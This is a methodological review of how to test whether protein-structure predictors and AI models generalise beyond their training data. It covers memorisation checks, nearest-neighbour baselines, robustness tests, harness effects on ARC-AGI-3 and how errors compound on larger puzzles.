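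*MIRAGE* (2026) considers the novelty of the protein and the ligand separately for a related task, predicting how strongly a ligand binds. It sorts the test cases by how well the training data covered the protein's family and by how much the ligand resembled known ones, then measures how closely the predictions of a model called Nesso-1 correlate with experiment. Accuracy depended on how well the training data covered the family. Ligand similarity made no detectable difference once the analysis took the family into account. In new families, the correlation was 0.26 higher for new ligands than for familiar ones, though the 95 percent interval ran from 0.01 to 0.50. A benchmark that sorted its cases by ligand alone would have missed the dependence on the training data. These results do not contradict Runs N' Poses, which measures poses rather than binding strength and takes the pocket into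 account in its score.

In August 2026, the OpenBind project released 717 new ligand-bound structures for evaluating co-folding models, according to *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026). Their similarity scores, not their release date, determine how many are novel in the sense used here.

### Coding agents with and without databases

By late 2026, the question of whether test cases were new also arose for general-purpose AI models, which learn from so much text and data that outsiders seldom know what was included. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs to carry out a task, can predict protein structures. The 12 agents, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a fixed time to predict the position of every atom in targets from CASP16,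 the 2024 round. They could not use auxiliary neural networks such as AlphaFold. They worked either "open-book", with access to databases of protein sequences and structures, or "closed-book", without them.

The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. A largely random model scores around 20, so without the databases even the best agent did little better than chance on average. The leading automatic server in CASP16 averaged 87.6 over 84 domains and scored above 50 on 83 of them, according to CASP's Prediction Center. The two sets of targets may differ, but that is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

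The average of 56.9 combines two very different results. Agents with databases scored near AlphaFold 3 on targets with a close template, but their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's on targets where a template search found no match. The average therefore depends heavily on how many of the targets had templates.

AlphaFold 3 did at least twice as well as the agents on the targets without templates, so a better method was possible. If no method could predict those structures, the agents' failure might only mean that the sequences did not contain enough information. If anything, the comparison favored the agents, because their language models are recent enough that their training data could include the published answers, whereas AlphaFold 3's training data ended in September 2021, long before CASP16.

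The low closed-book score suggests that the models could not reproduce many of those answers from memory, but it is only weak evidence that the answers were absent from training. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, report that leading language models have stored nearly all the facts in their tests but often fail to recall them. Dickson (2026), in *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning*, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of those facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. The tests used facts in words, and a list of atomic coordinates is probably much harder to recall.

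The fall from 56.9 to 24.1 also doesn't show which database mattered. Removing both takes away the templates and the related sequences together, and AlphaFold relies heavily on related sequences. Separate runs, each with only one database, would show how much each contributed.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents in protein folding. That is fair if people expected agents to be useless without a specialised neural network, since it is impressive that an agent can write its own template-modelling software in a limited time. But the results do not show that agents can replace AlphaFold 3 where prediction is most needed.

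The team checked whether Rosetta, a long-established molecular modelling program, and a traditional force field (a formula for the energy of a structure) could pick out the better of two attempts by the same agent. Both did barely better than chance. An agent that used them to choose between its attempts would therefore gain almost nothing from a second try, and a score based on the better of two attempts would overstate its performance.

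### Protein sequences in Claude's training data

The computational biologist Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, looked for evidence of what the language models had learned from. Tu chose 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea, in 167 families of unknown function. None of the families had a solved structure or more than three papers about it, and none of the proteins was 90 percent or more identical to another in the UniProt sequence database. Famous proteins would not have worked, because a model could have learned their sequences from papers instead of a sequence database. Most leading models can recite the sequence of green fluorescent protein, for example, but countless papers print it.

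Tu cut each protein at five points, gave a model the part before the cut, and had it predict the next ten amino acids, scoring only the first. He repeated the test on a shuffled copy of the same protein. Shuffling keeps the same amino acids but destroys their order, so a model that just predicts common ones does equally well on both. The difference between the two accuracies measures how much of the model's accuracy comes from the order.

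| Model | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT, Gemini and open-weight models | 0 to 3 |

ProGen3 and ProtGPT3 are specialised models that learn only from protein sequences. Fable 5.2 beat both, with 54 percent correct on real proteins and 9 percent on shuffled ones. It did so even in families that no paper discusses, so the result is hard to explain by what people have written about proteins. In Tu's test of 257 families, the smallest with about 20 members, the newest Claude models also did better on larger families, as the specialised models do. General rules of protein chemistry worked out from textbooks would not obviously help a model more when a family has more known members.

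The models could still have been reproducing memorised sequences, so Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff. None had an earlier relative that was 50 percent or more identical. The latest Claude models still predicted them. The models can't have memorised these sequences, so they must have learned patterns that carry over to distant relatives. The 56 proteins may not be entirely novel, though, since proteins well below 50 percent identity often belong to the same family.

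Tu's evidence is indirect, because Tu infers what was in the training data from model behaviour, but I know of no simpler explanation that fits both the family-size result and the other models' near-zero scores.

Tu's test concerns sequences, though, not structures. Fable 5.2 is the best model in that test and also the best agent in Dream-Folding-Bench, where it averaged only 24.1 without databases. Being able to predict the next amino acid is evidently not enough to predict a protein's structure.

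### Whether recall and search are a legitimate method

Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, responds to people who had begun to predict the end of specialised models like AlphaFold. He attributes their enthusiasm to recent releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, and to an independent benchmark in which leading models, tested under the conditions of the early CASP contests, beat the best automatic methods of that time.

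That comparison may not have been a blind test, even with the tools and time limits of an early contest. If it used the original targets, whose structures have been public since the 1990s, the model may have been trained on answers that predictors in 1994 did not have.

The language models also had different amounts of help from specialised models in the laboratory results. OpenAI's release of 24 November, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, is mainly about designing proteins, not predicting the structures of existing ones. In its first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binding proteins, but specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of the 322 designs bound their targets. In earlier design work, described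 in Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Claude ran open-source specialised models with a budget of up to $10,000 per target. That work shows skill in using tools, but it is little evidence of whether a language model can replace them.

Some months earlier, Ouyang had tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would, and monitored its reasoning for signs of memorisation. He concluded that the models rely on recall. The closed-book scores in Dream-Folding-Bench are consistent with this, since an agent that could reason from sequence to structure should not lose more than half its score without the databases. But the finding may not hold for Mythos 5.1's successors, since Tu's measure of sequence knowledge tripled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

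The agents' predictions could still be useful even if Ouyang is right. Template modelling is a form of search, and CASP has accepted it since 1994. AlphaFold2 also used known structures and related sequences, and nobody disqualified it for relying on them. A biologist with a new variant of a well-studied enzyme needs an accurate model, and may not care whether it came from physics or from a related protein in a database.

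*Learning to Fold Proteins Using Energy Landscape Theory* (2013) describes a family of folding models, begun around 1989, that used ideas from neural networks designed to act as memories. Given the sequence of a protein whose structure was stored, or a very similar sequence, the early versions could "recall" the right structure. Researchers later found that such models could sometimes "generalize", which meant producing a structure closer to the true one than that of any related protein in the database.

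That definition is more useful than an argument about whether a model reasons. A model can score well by recalling the published structure of the test protein, but it can't do this for a protein that nobody has measured. Recalling the structures of related proteins and combining them into something better than any one of them is a real method of prediction, and it will work on new proteins to the extent that they have relatives. Recall and search can therefore support a claim to have solved the familiar part of the problem, but on present evidence not the part involving proteins without templates, where the agents scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3.

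### Three checks

Readers can often test a claim of novelty themselves if the developers publish their predictions for each case. The most informative check is to sort the cases into bins by similarity to the training data and calculate the success rate in each. The similarity measure should suit the task. For a binding pose, for example, it should cover both the pocket and the ligand. If the right measure is unclear, several are worth trying, because MIRAGE found a strong dependence on the protein family and none on the ligand. The number of cases in each bin should also be reported, because even a perfect result on ten cases is weak evidence.

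A nearest-neighbour baseline shows how much of the score could come from copying training answers. For each test case, the baseline copies the answer from the most similar training case, and the copy is scored as a prediction. In structure prediction, this means scoring the best template unchanged. The table gives an invented example with 100 cases.

| Similarity to training data | Cases | Method correct | Copying correct |
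|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 66 | 63 |
| Medium | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| Low | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 69 |

The method scores 80 percent, but copying alone scores 69 percent. On the 30 less familiar cases, the method gets 14 right and copying gets 6, so the method has learned something that carries over to them, though it still fails on more than half. If it had done no better than copying on these cases, the 80 percent would mostly have reflected how many familiar cases the benchmark contained.

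For AI agents that can search, a closed-book run shows how much they depend on outside information. Removing one source at a time is best, with runs that allow sequences only, structures only, and neither. The searches in the open-book runs also need checking, in case the agent found the test answer. An agent may also have the answer stored in its language model, where removing the databases has no effect. This can be tested by giving the model only the name or number of a test case, without the sequence or the problem description, and asking for the answer. A correct reply must come from memory, but a wrong reply is weaker evidence that the answer isn't stored, because models often fail to recall what they have stored. The run should therefore allow plenty of reasoning and include some cases that became public only after the training cutoff.

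## Testing whether correct answers survive changed conditions

A method that succeeds on new cases can still be unreliable in ordinary use. The new cases may come from the same narrow source as the old ones. Researchers usually run each case only once, so they can't tell a dependable answer from a lucky one. The method may also have relied on a cue that doesn't work outside the benchmark.

*zPocket* (2026) tests programs that locate pockets, the places on a protein where a small molecule could bind. Its test pockets became public too late for co-folding models to have trained on them. Few were novel, though, so the average score mostly reflects performance on pockets that closely resemble known ones. A similarity split would remove the familiar pockets, but the test would still lack proteins that laboratories cannot measure.

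### Four kinds of robustness

Robustness covers several properties, and a method can have some of them without the others.

| Property | How to test it | Example in structure prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Run the same case again | Same sequence, different random starting point |
| Invariance | Make a change that should not matter | List the chains of a complex in another order |
| Sensitivity | Make a change that should alter the answer | Block the pocket where a ligand binds |
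| Transfer | Keep the task but change the conditions | Predict a protein's shape in the cell instead of in a crystal |

Invariance and sensitivity have to be tested together. A program that put every ligand in the same pocket, whatever the protein's sequence, would pass every test of invariance and fail only when someone changed the pocket.

Language models can have the same combination of strengths and weaknesses. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares AI models with human survey respondents. One model, Scout, was more consistent than people when asked the same question again, repeating its answer about 93 percent of the time. But it also contradicted itself more often than people do, on about 21 percent of opposing personality statements, such as being quiet and being talkative.

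Whether a model should give the same answer after a change can depend on its purpose. In the same benchmark, when questions about values were reworded, people gave matching answers about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models always did. Such perfect consistency is a defect in a model meant to stand in for survey respondents, although it would be desirable in one that predicts structures.

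### Repeated tries

If a method is right 97 percent of the time and its tries are independent, its chance of being right ten times in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. The chance of an unbroken run falls below half by the 23rd try. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates can compound this way when an AI agent must get many steps right in one job.

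But repeated tries at the same case are rarely independent, because some cases are harder for the method than others. Let pᵢ be the method's success rate on case i. If there are n cases, the chance of ten successes in a row on a randomly chosen case is

R = (1/n) Σ pᵢ¹⁰

R is 74 percent if the method has a 97 percent chance of being right on every case, but 97 percent if it always gets the same 97 cases out of 100 right and always fails on the other three. If the average chance stays at 97 percent, any variation between cases raises R above 74 percent, because the average of the chances' tenth powers is then larger than the tenth power of their average.

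These two methods have the same score on a single try, but they need different remedies. Running the first method three times on each case and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to at least 99.7 percent. Repeating the second method would not help, because a user with one of the three bad cases would get the same wrong answer every time.

Real AI models are often closer to the second kind. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and 19.5 percent of the runs succeeded. The agent failed 83 tasks all eight times and solved ten all eight times. If every run had had a 19.5 percent chance of success, about 23 tasks would have failed every time, and almost certainly none would have succeeded every time. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 50 answers from one language model to each question in six benchmarks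 and split each question's answers into two halves. The success rates in the two halves had a rank correlation of about 0.85 or higher on every benchmark. The model's success rate is therefore largely a stable property of the question.

Different models also tend to fail on the same cases. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models each tried 2,876 questions three times, and no model ever answered 461 of the questions (16 percent) correctly. Some of these may have faulty answer keys, but the models' errors can also have a common cause. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on another visual test by cause. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

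### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured repeatability and invariance together. Their benchmark, from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

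The main score, family pass⁴, counts a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly on four tries each. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, one error in 16 answers fails the family. However, Google collected six answers per question. The usual way to estimate success on four tries from six answers is to calculate the share of the 15 possible groups of four that are entirely correct. With one error, only five of the 15 groups are entirely correct, so the estimate for that question falls from 100 percent to 33 percent.

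The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent on family pass⁴, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent, and all scored 100 percent on a looser measure that gives credit for success within four tries. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks show the best a model can do but not how often it falls short of that.

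The fall from about 97 to 86 percent is smaller than independent errors would produce. At 97 percent accuracy, the chance of getting 16 independent answers all right is 0.97¹⁶, or 61 percent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 70 percent of families, but it passed 92.4 percent, so its errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Astra is therefore more dependable than its average accuracy suggests on most questions of this kind, and considerably less dependable on a few.

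The 86 percent is hard to apply to everyday use because of how Google chose the questions. An original question could enter the benchmark only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This removed questions that all five models answered correctly every time, so the benchmark contains more questions that models tend to get wrong than a random sample of easy questions would. The leading models would probably score higher than 86 percent on such a sample. Estimating that score would require knowing how many candidate questions the filter rejected and how common each kind of question is in practice.

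However, a question could pass the filter without exposing a serious weakness in the models. Suppose each of the five earlier models had a 98 percent chance of answering some question correctly. The chance of at least one error in the 20 answers would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent, so a third of such questions would pass. The leading models in the results are also newer than the five used for the selection, so Google did not choose the questions based on those models' own mistakes. The 86 percent is therefore less biased than if Google had used the same models for selection and testing.

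The score also doesn't show that the leading models are less reliable than people. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but Faisal reports that their average on a single attempt was 90.8 percent, lower than the top models' 96 to 98. Nobody reported giving one person all 16 attempts in a family, and a fair comparison would need some care because people would presumably remember their earlier answers. The exam does show that a model can score 97 percent on single tries and still fail repeatedly on particular elementary questions, mostly ones that involve looking closely at a picture. Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers.

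### Mutated binding sites

Consistency is no help if a method gives the same answer after the correct one has changed. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested co-folding models for this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein–ligand interactions*. Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They took the residues that line the ATP pocket and replaced them in three ways, so that ATP should no longer bind as before:

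- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold ATP in place
- with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket
- with residues that differ in shape and chemistry from the originals

Masters and colleagues then had four models, including AlphaFold 3, predict the structure of each mutant together with ATP. For the glycine mutant, all four placed ATP in essentially its original pose. For the other two mutants, the models also tended to place ATP in or near the old pocket, sometimes with physically impossible overlaps between atoms. Masters and colleagues concluded that the models had overfitted to patterns in their training data and not learned the physics of binding.

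The glycine result is the least convincing. ATP also forms hydrogen bonds with the enzyme's backbone, which the glycine mutations leave in place, so some ATP could plausibly still bind at the old site. The phenylalanine mutant is a better test because it should leave no room for ATP. The study did not include a laboratory measurement for either mutant, and a protein with that many mutations might not fold at all.

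The models' defenders can also argue that the test measures something the models were not meant to do. Developers train co-folding models on complexes that exist, and the models must place the ligand somewhere even if it does not bind. The sequence alignment also affects the prediction, since a search for relatives of the mutant still finds natural enzymes with an intact ATP pocket. DeepMind had warned users of its earlier database that it had not validated AlphaFold for predicting the effects of mutations. On this view, a model could still pass if its confidence estimate fell sharply for the mutants, since a user would then know to distrust the pose.

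That defence narrows what a good score can show. Many drugs stop working because a mutation changes the pocket they bind to, and predicting this requires a model that responds to mutations. High accuracy on natural complexes is not evidence that a model does so, because it can place ATP correctly by recognising a familiar kind of enzyme. The overlapping atoms are strong evidence that models sometimes rely on such recognition even when the result is physically impossible. They do not show how often the models are wrong about natural proteins. Measuring that requires ordinary test cases sorted by novelty.

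A more informative test would use single mutations whose effects laboratories have measured, half of them harmless and half disruptive. A model that never changed its prediction would get all the harmless ones right and all the disruptive ones wrong, scoring 50 percent overall. Reporting accuracy separately for each half would reveal this failure.

### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins, called fold-switching proteins, can rearrange part of their chain into a different fold, often in response to a change in their surroundings. In the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, one end of the chain changes from a pair of helices into a barrel of flat strands. The sequence stays the same, so a program that returns one structure per sequence can't be right under both conditions.

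Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested whether AlphaFold could predict both folds of proteins that switch between two. They pooled more than 280,000 models from several versions of AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3, so there were many attempts at each protein. The pooled models included both folds for 35 percent of the fold switchers that were probably in the training data. For seven fold switchers outside the training data, the researchers generated roughly 280,000 more models and found both folds for only one. AlphaFold2 also tended to give the wrong models higher confidence scores, so a user who did not know the second fold could not have used the scores to pick it out.

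The gap between 35 percent and one in seven is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it. With only seven proteins, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the success rate runs from about 3 to 51 percent, which includes 35. The unfamiliar proteins may also have been harder for other reasons.

Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, used a better control: CFold, a version of the AlphaFold2 network trained on a smaller set of structures. AlphaFold2 had trained on the alternative folds of eight fold switchers, from six protein families, but CFold's training set left them out. Schafer and Porter generated between 1,300 and 4,400 structures for each protein, and CFold found only one of the alternative folds accurately and with high confidence. Because the proteins were the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference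 between the two networks' results. But CFold's smaller training set may have made it a weaker predictor in general, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of memorisation. The published version's title adds "some" before "fold-switched conformations", which narrows the claim.

Other researchers propose that AlphaFold2 succeeds by combining evidence from related sequences with a learned approximation of a protein's energy. If so, it could find a second fold that it had never seen. Some of them try to get AlphaFold2 to predict the second fold by giving it fewer related sequences, which weakens the evidence for the main one. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* argues instead that AlphaFold2 uses sophisticated pattern recognition, and notes that structures predicted from very few related sequences, especially fewer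 than 30, may be less accurate.

The review *Fold-switching proteins* reports that AlphaFold2 and similar programs can miss the second fold even when the alignment clearly contains evidence for it. This is hard to reconcile with the energy explanation, because programs that weighed the evidence by a reliable estimate of energy should find both folds in those cases. Memorisation can't fully explain the results either, since one success outside CFold's training data shows that predicting an unseen fold is possible at least occasionally. A later review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, reports that deep-learning models still readily predict the dominant fold but are often poor at predicting the alternative.

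These failures hardly matter for predicting the structure a protein chain takes when it crystallises, since one accurate fold is enough, but they count heavily against any claim to predict how a protein behaves in the cell. Nobody knows how many proteins they affect, because laboratories have found proteins that switch folds mostly by chance and current programs are poor at discovering new ones.

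### One model, two setups

A score can also depend on the software around a method. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general reasoning. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

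By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, scored at best 99.9 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but only 62.7 percent on the standard one.

In the standard setup, the model carries only its own notes from one request to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. OpenAI had argued for these changes in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings made the comparison fair.

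For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results for both setups. The table shows them at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the adapted setup, but it made a large and uneven difference with the standard one. A little reasoning was worse than none there, possibly because the standard setup discards hidden reasoning, and a model that does none loses nothing. Greater spending can't explain the adapted setup's advantage, since its best run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run cost about $26,000.

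The 99.9 percent score therefore supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra, with the memory features its developer provides, can learn games of this kind as efficiently as people do. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player uses, not only on whether it finishes the game. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, in the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The adaptation is the same for every game, so it does not count against the model's generality across games.

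The 62.7 percent figure measures how well the model performs when it can keep only its own notes. That is the relevant figure for a company whose software discards the model's reasoning, and the shared interface makes it easier to compare models from different developers. The same model solves the remaining games when it can keep its reasoning, so the figure is not evidence that it can't solve them.

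The choice of setup might even change which model ranks first. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about 2 points (100 percent to 97.72 percent), while GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the two setups differed by 37 points. Someone choosing between models should compare them on the setup closest to their own software.

The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so neither setup covers less orderly tasks. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's results a major milestone but says it is not claiming that the model has general intelligence, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

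## Checking whether performance holds for larger cases and rises with more computation

Real problems are often larger and less orderly than benchmark cases. A protein can have 50 residues or several thousand, and a programming job can take an hour or a month. When a method fails on large cases, its developers often hope to fix the failures with more training data, a bigger model or more attempts at each case. Showing that accuracy holds as cases grow and showing that extra computation removes the remaining failures require separate tests.

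### How errors compound

Errors compound over the parts of a single case just as they do over repeated tries. If a case has L parts, and a method gets each one right independently with probability p, its chance of getting the whole case right is

P = p^L

With p = 0.99, the chance of getting all L parts right, P = p^L, is 90 percent for 10 parts, 37 percent for 100 and 0.7 percent for 500. Solving P = 1/2 for the error rate per part, 1 − p, gives about 0.69/L. To keep succeeding half the time, a method therefore has to halve its error rate each time the cases double in size.

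The formula is only a baseline. A method can do better if it checks its work, and will do worse if its accuracy on each part falls in larger cases. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), a paper about a small puzzle-solving network, includes an example of such a fall in accuracy. It reports how well a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, filled in sudoku grids after training on 1,000 puzzles with the same number of blanks. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the result for one blank.

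| Blank cells | Solved on one try | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 94.5% |
| 8 | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| 16 | 55.9% | 79.8% |
| 32 | 8.7% | 63.7% |

At 32 blanks, the implied error rate per blank is about 7 percent, up from 1.4 percent. More blanks leave fewer digits to reason from, so each blank is harder to fill.

Compounding applies to scores that require the whole answer to be right. GDT_TS averages over residues, so a constant error rate per residue would give about the same score at any size. Large proteins can still score lower because an error in an angle displaces distant residues more. If a model has the angle between two halves of a protein wrong by 2 degrees, a residue 60 ångströms from the hinge is about 2 ångströms out of place, and one 120 ångströms away is about 4 out. GDT_TS uses the same distance cutoffs for proteins of every size, so the same error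 in the angle lowers a large protein's score more.

### Protein size in CASP16

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found that target size seemed to affect prediction accuracy in CASP16, the 2024 round, more than any other factor they examined. Of the round's 54 single-chain evaluation units, 21 had a best GDT_TS under 90, the approximate experimental ceiling. Only three of those 21 came from targets smaller than 500 residues, and one of the three was an NMR structure, a type that nearly always agrees less well with predictions. Over the last three rounds, predictions for membrane proteins were as accurate as for others, though there were only 15 such units, and predictions for viral proteins were only slightly less accurate. The depth of the sequence alignment had little effect, but very few targets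 had shallow alignments.

The failure rate for large proteins also depends on how many of them reached 90, which these counts don't show. If 24 of the 54 units came from large targets, 75 percent of the large ones fell short, compared with 10 percent of the small ones. If 40 came from large targets, the rates would be 45 percent for large and 21 percent for small. Large targets fell short more often in both cases, but the gap is much wider in the first. A unit that scores 88 may also be accurate enough for many uses.

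A benchmark limited to targets under 500 residues would have left out 18 of the 21 units that fell short. Its scores would have been close to the maximum, and a reader might have concluded that the problem was solved. Splitting large proteins into domains can have a similar effect, though 42 of the 54 units in CASP16 were whole chains. A developer who reports results for small proteins should limit the claim to small proteins, or plot accuracy against length and show where the data end.

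### Puzzles that grow

Logic puzzles allow a cleaner test because researchers can generate them at any size without changing the rules. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 puzzles in which a solver works out from clues who lives in each of several houses, what they drink and so on. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, from 4 for the smallest puzzles to about 10¹⁷ for the largest. The puzzles fall into four size classes.

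| Model | All | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top two are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Their accuracy fell later than that of the others, but it still fell. (The o1 figures are the best of three runs.)

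A few months later, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple made the stronger claim, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, that the reasoning models they tested lacked problem-solving skills that generalise. They gave the models four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On every puzzle, each model's accuracy dropped to about zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm made no meaningful difference.

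In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiments were at fault. Models can write only a limited number of tokens (word fragments), and a full list of moves for a large tower exceeds that limit. Some models said they were stopping to keep the answer short. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a three-person boat had no solution, but models got zero for failing to solve them. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

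Lawsen's objections do not explain most of the collapse. Lawsen was right that some puzzles were unsolvable, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped them, along with towers of more than 12 disks. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, while a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 by Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models were making errors, not abbreviating their answers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most eight disks to avoid the dispute, and none of its models' answers were cut off. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

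The program test shows that the models knew the algorithm. Carrying out hundreds of steps without an error is a separate ability, which a user who can run the program doesn't need from the model.

The sharp collapse is weak evidence about how the models reason, because a small, constant error rate per move can produce it alone. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance of finishing without an error falls quickly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its eight-disk puzzles, which a constant accuracy of 99.33 percent per move would explain. The same accuracy would give 81 percent success with five disks, 43 percent with seven and 3 percent with nine.

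In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found sharp drops in accuracy on nine kinds of puzzle with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They took abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching, arguing that real algorithmic reasoning should degrade gradually. But the p^L formula, which they also give, predicts an abrupt fall on the Tower of Hanoi even for a solver that applies the right algorithm with occasional slips. A constant error rate can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples were rarer in its training data, while Lawsen points out that each move in the tower is easy to choose.

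### What 2026 models do

The sizes at which models fail have changed quickly. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) covers 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Models released before late 2024 solved almost no puzzles and OpenAI's o3 solved 3 percent, but success rates rose steeply from about November 2025. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports a similar jump. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 very hard sudokus and none of 200 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. In October, newer models tried 50 of each, plus 50 "snowflake" sudokus on irregular grids.

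| Model | Hard sudoku | Hard snowflake sudoku | Shortest path through a maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% |

Output limits still account for some failures. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 23 of the sudokus and reached the cap of 100,000 tokens on 14 of them. In the mazes, the most common error was a path longer than the shortest one, which is a real mistake, but the next most common was a malformed grid, usually with a row one character short.

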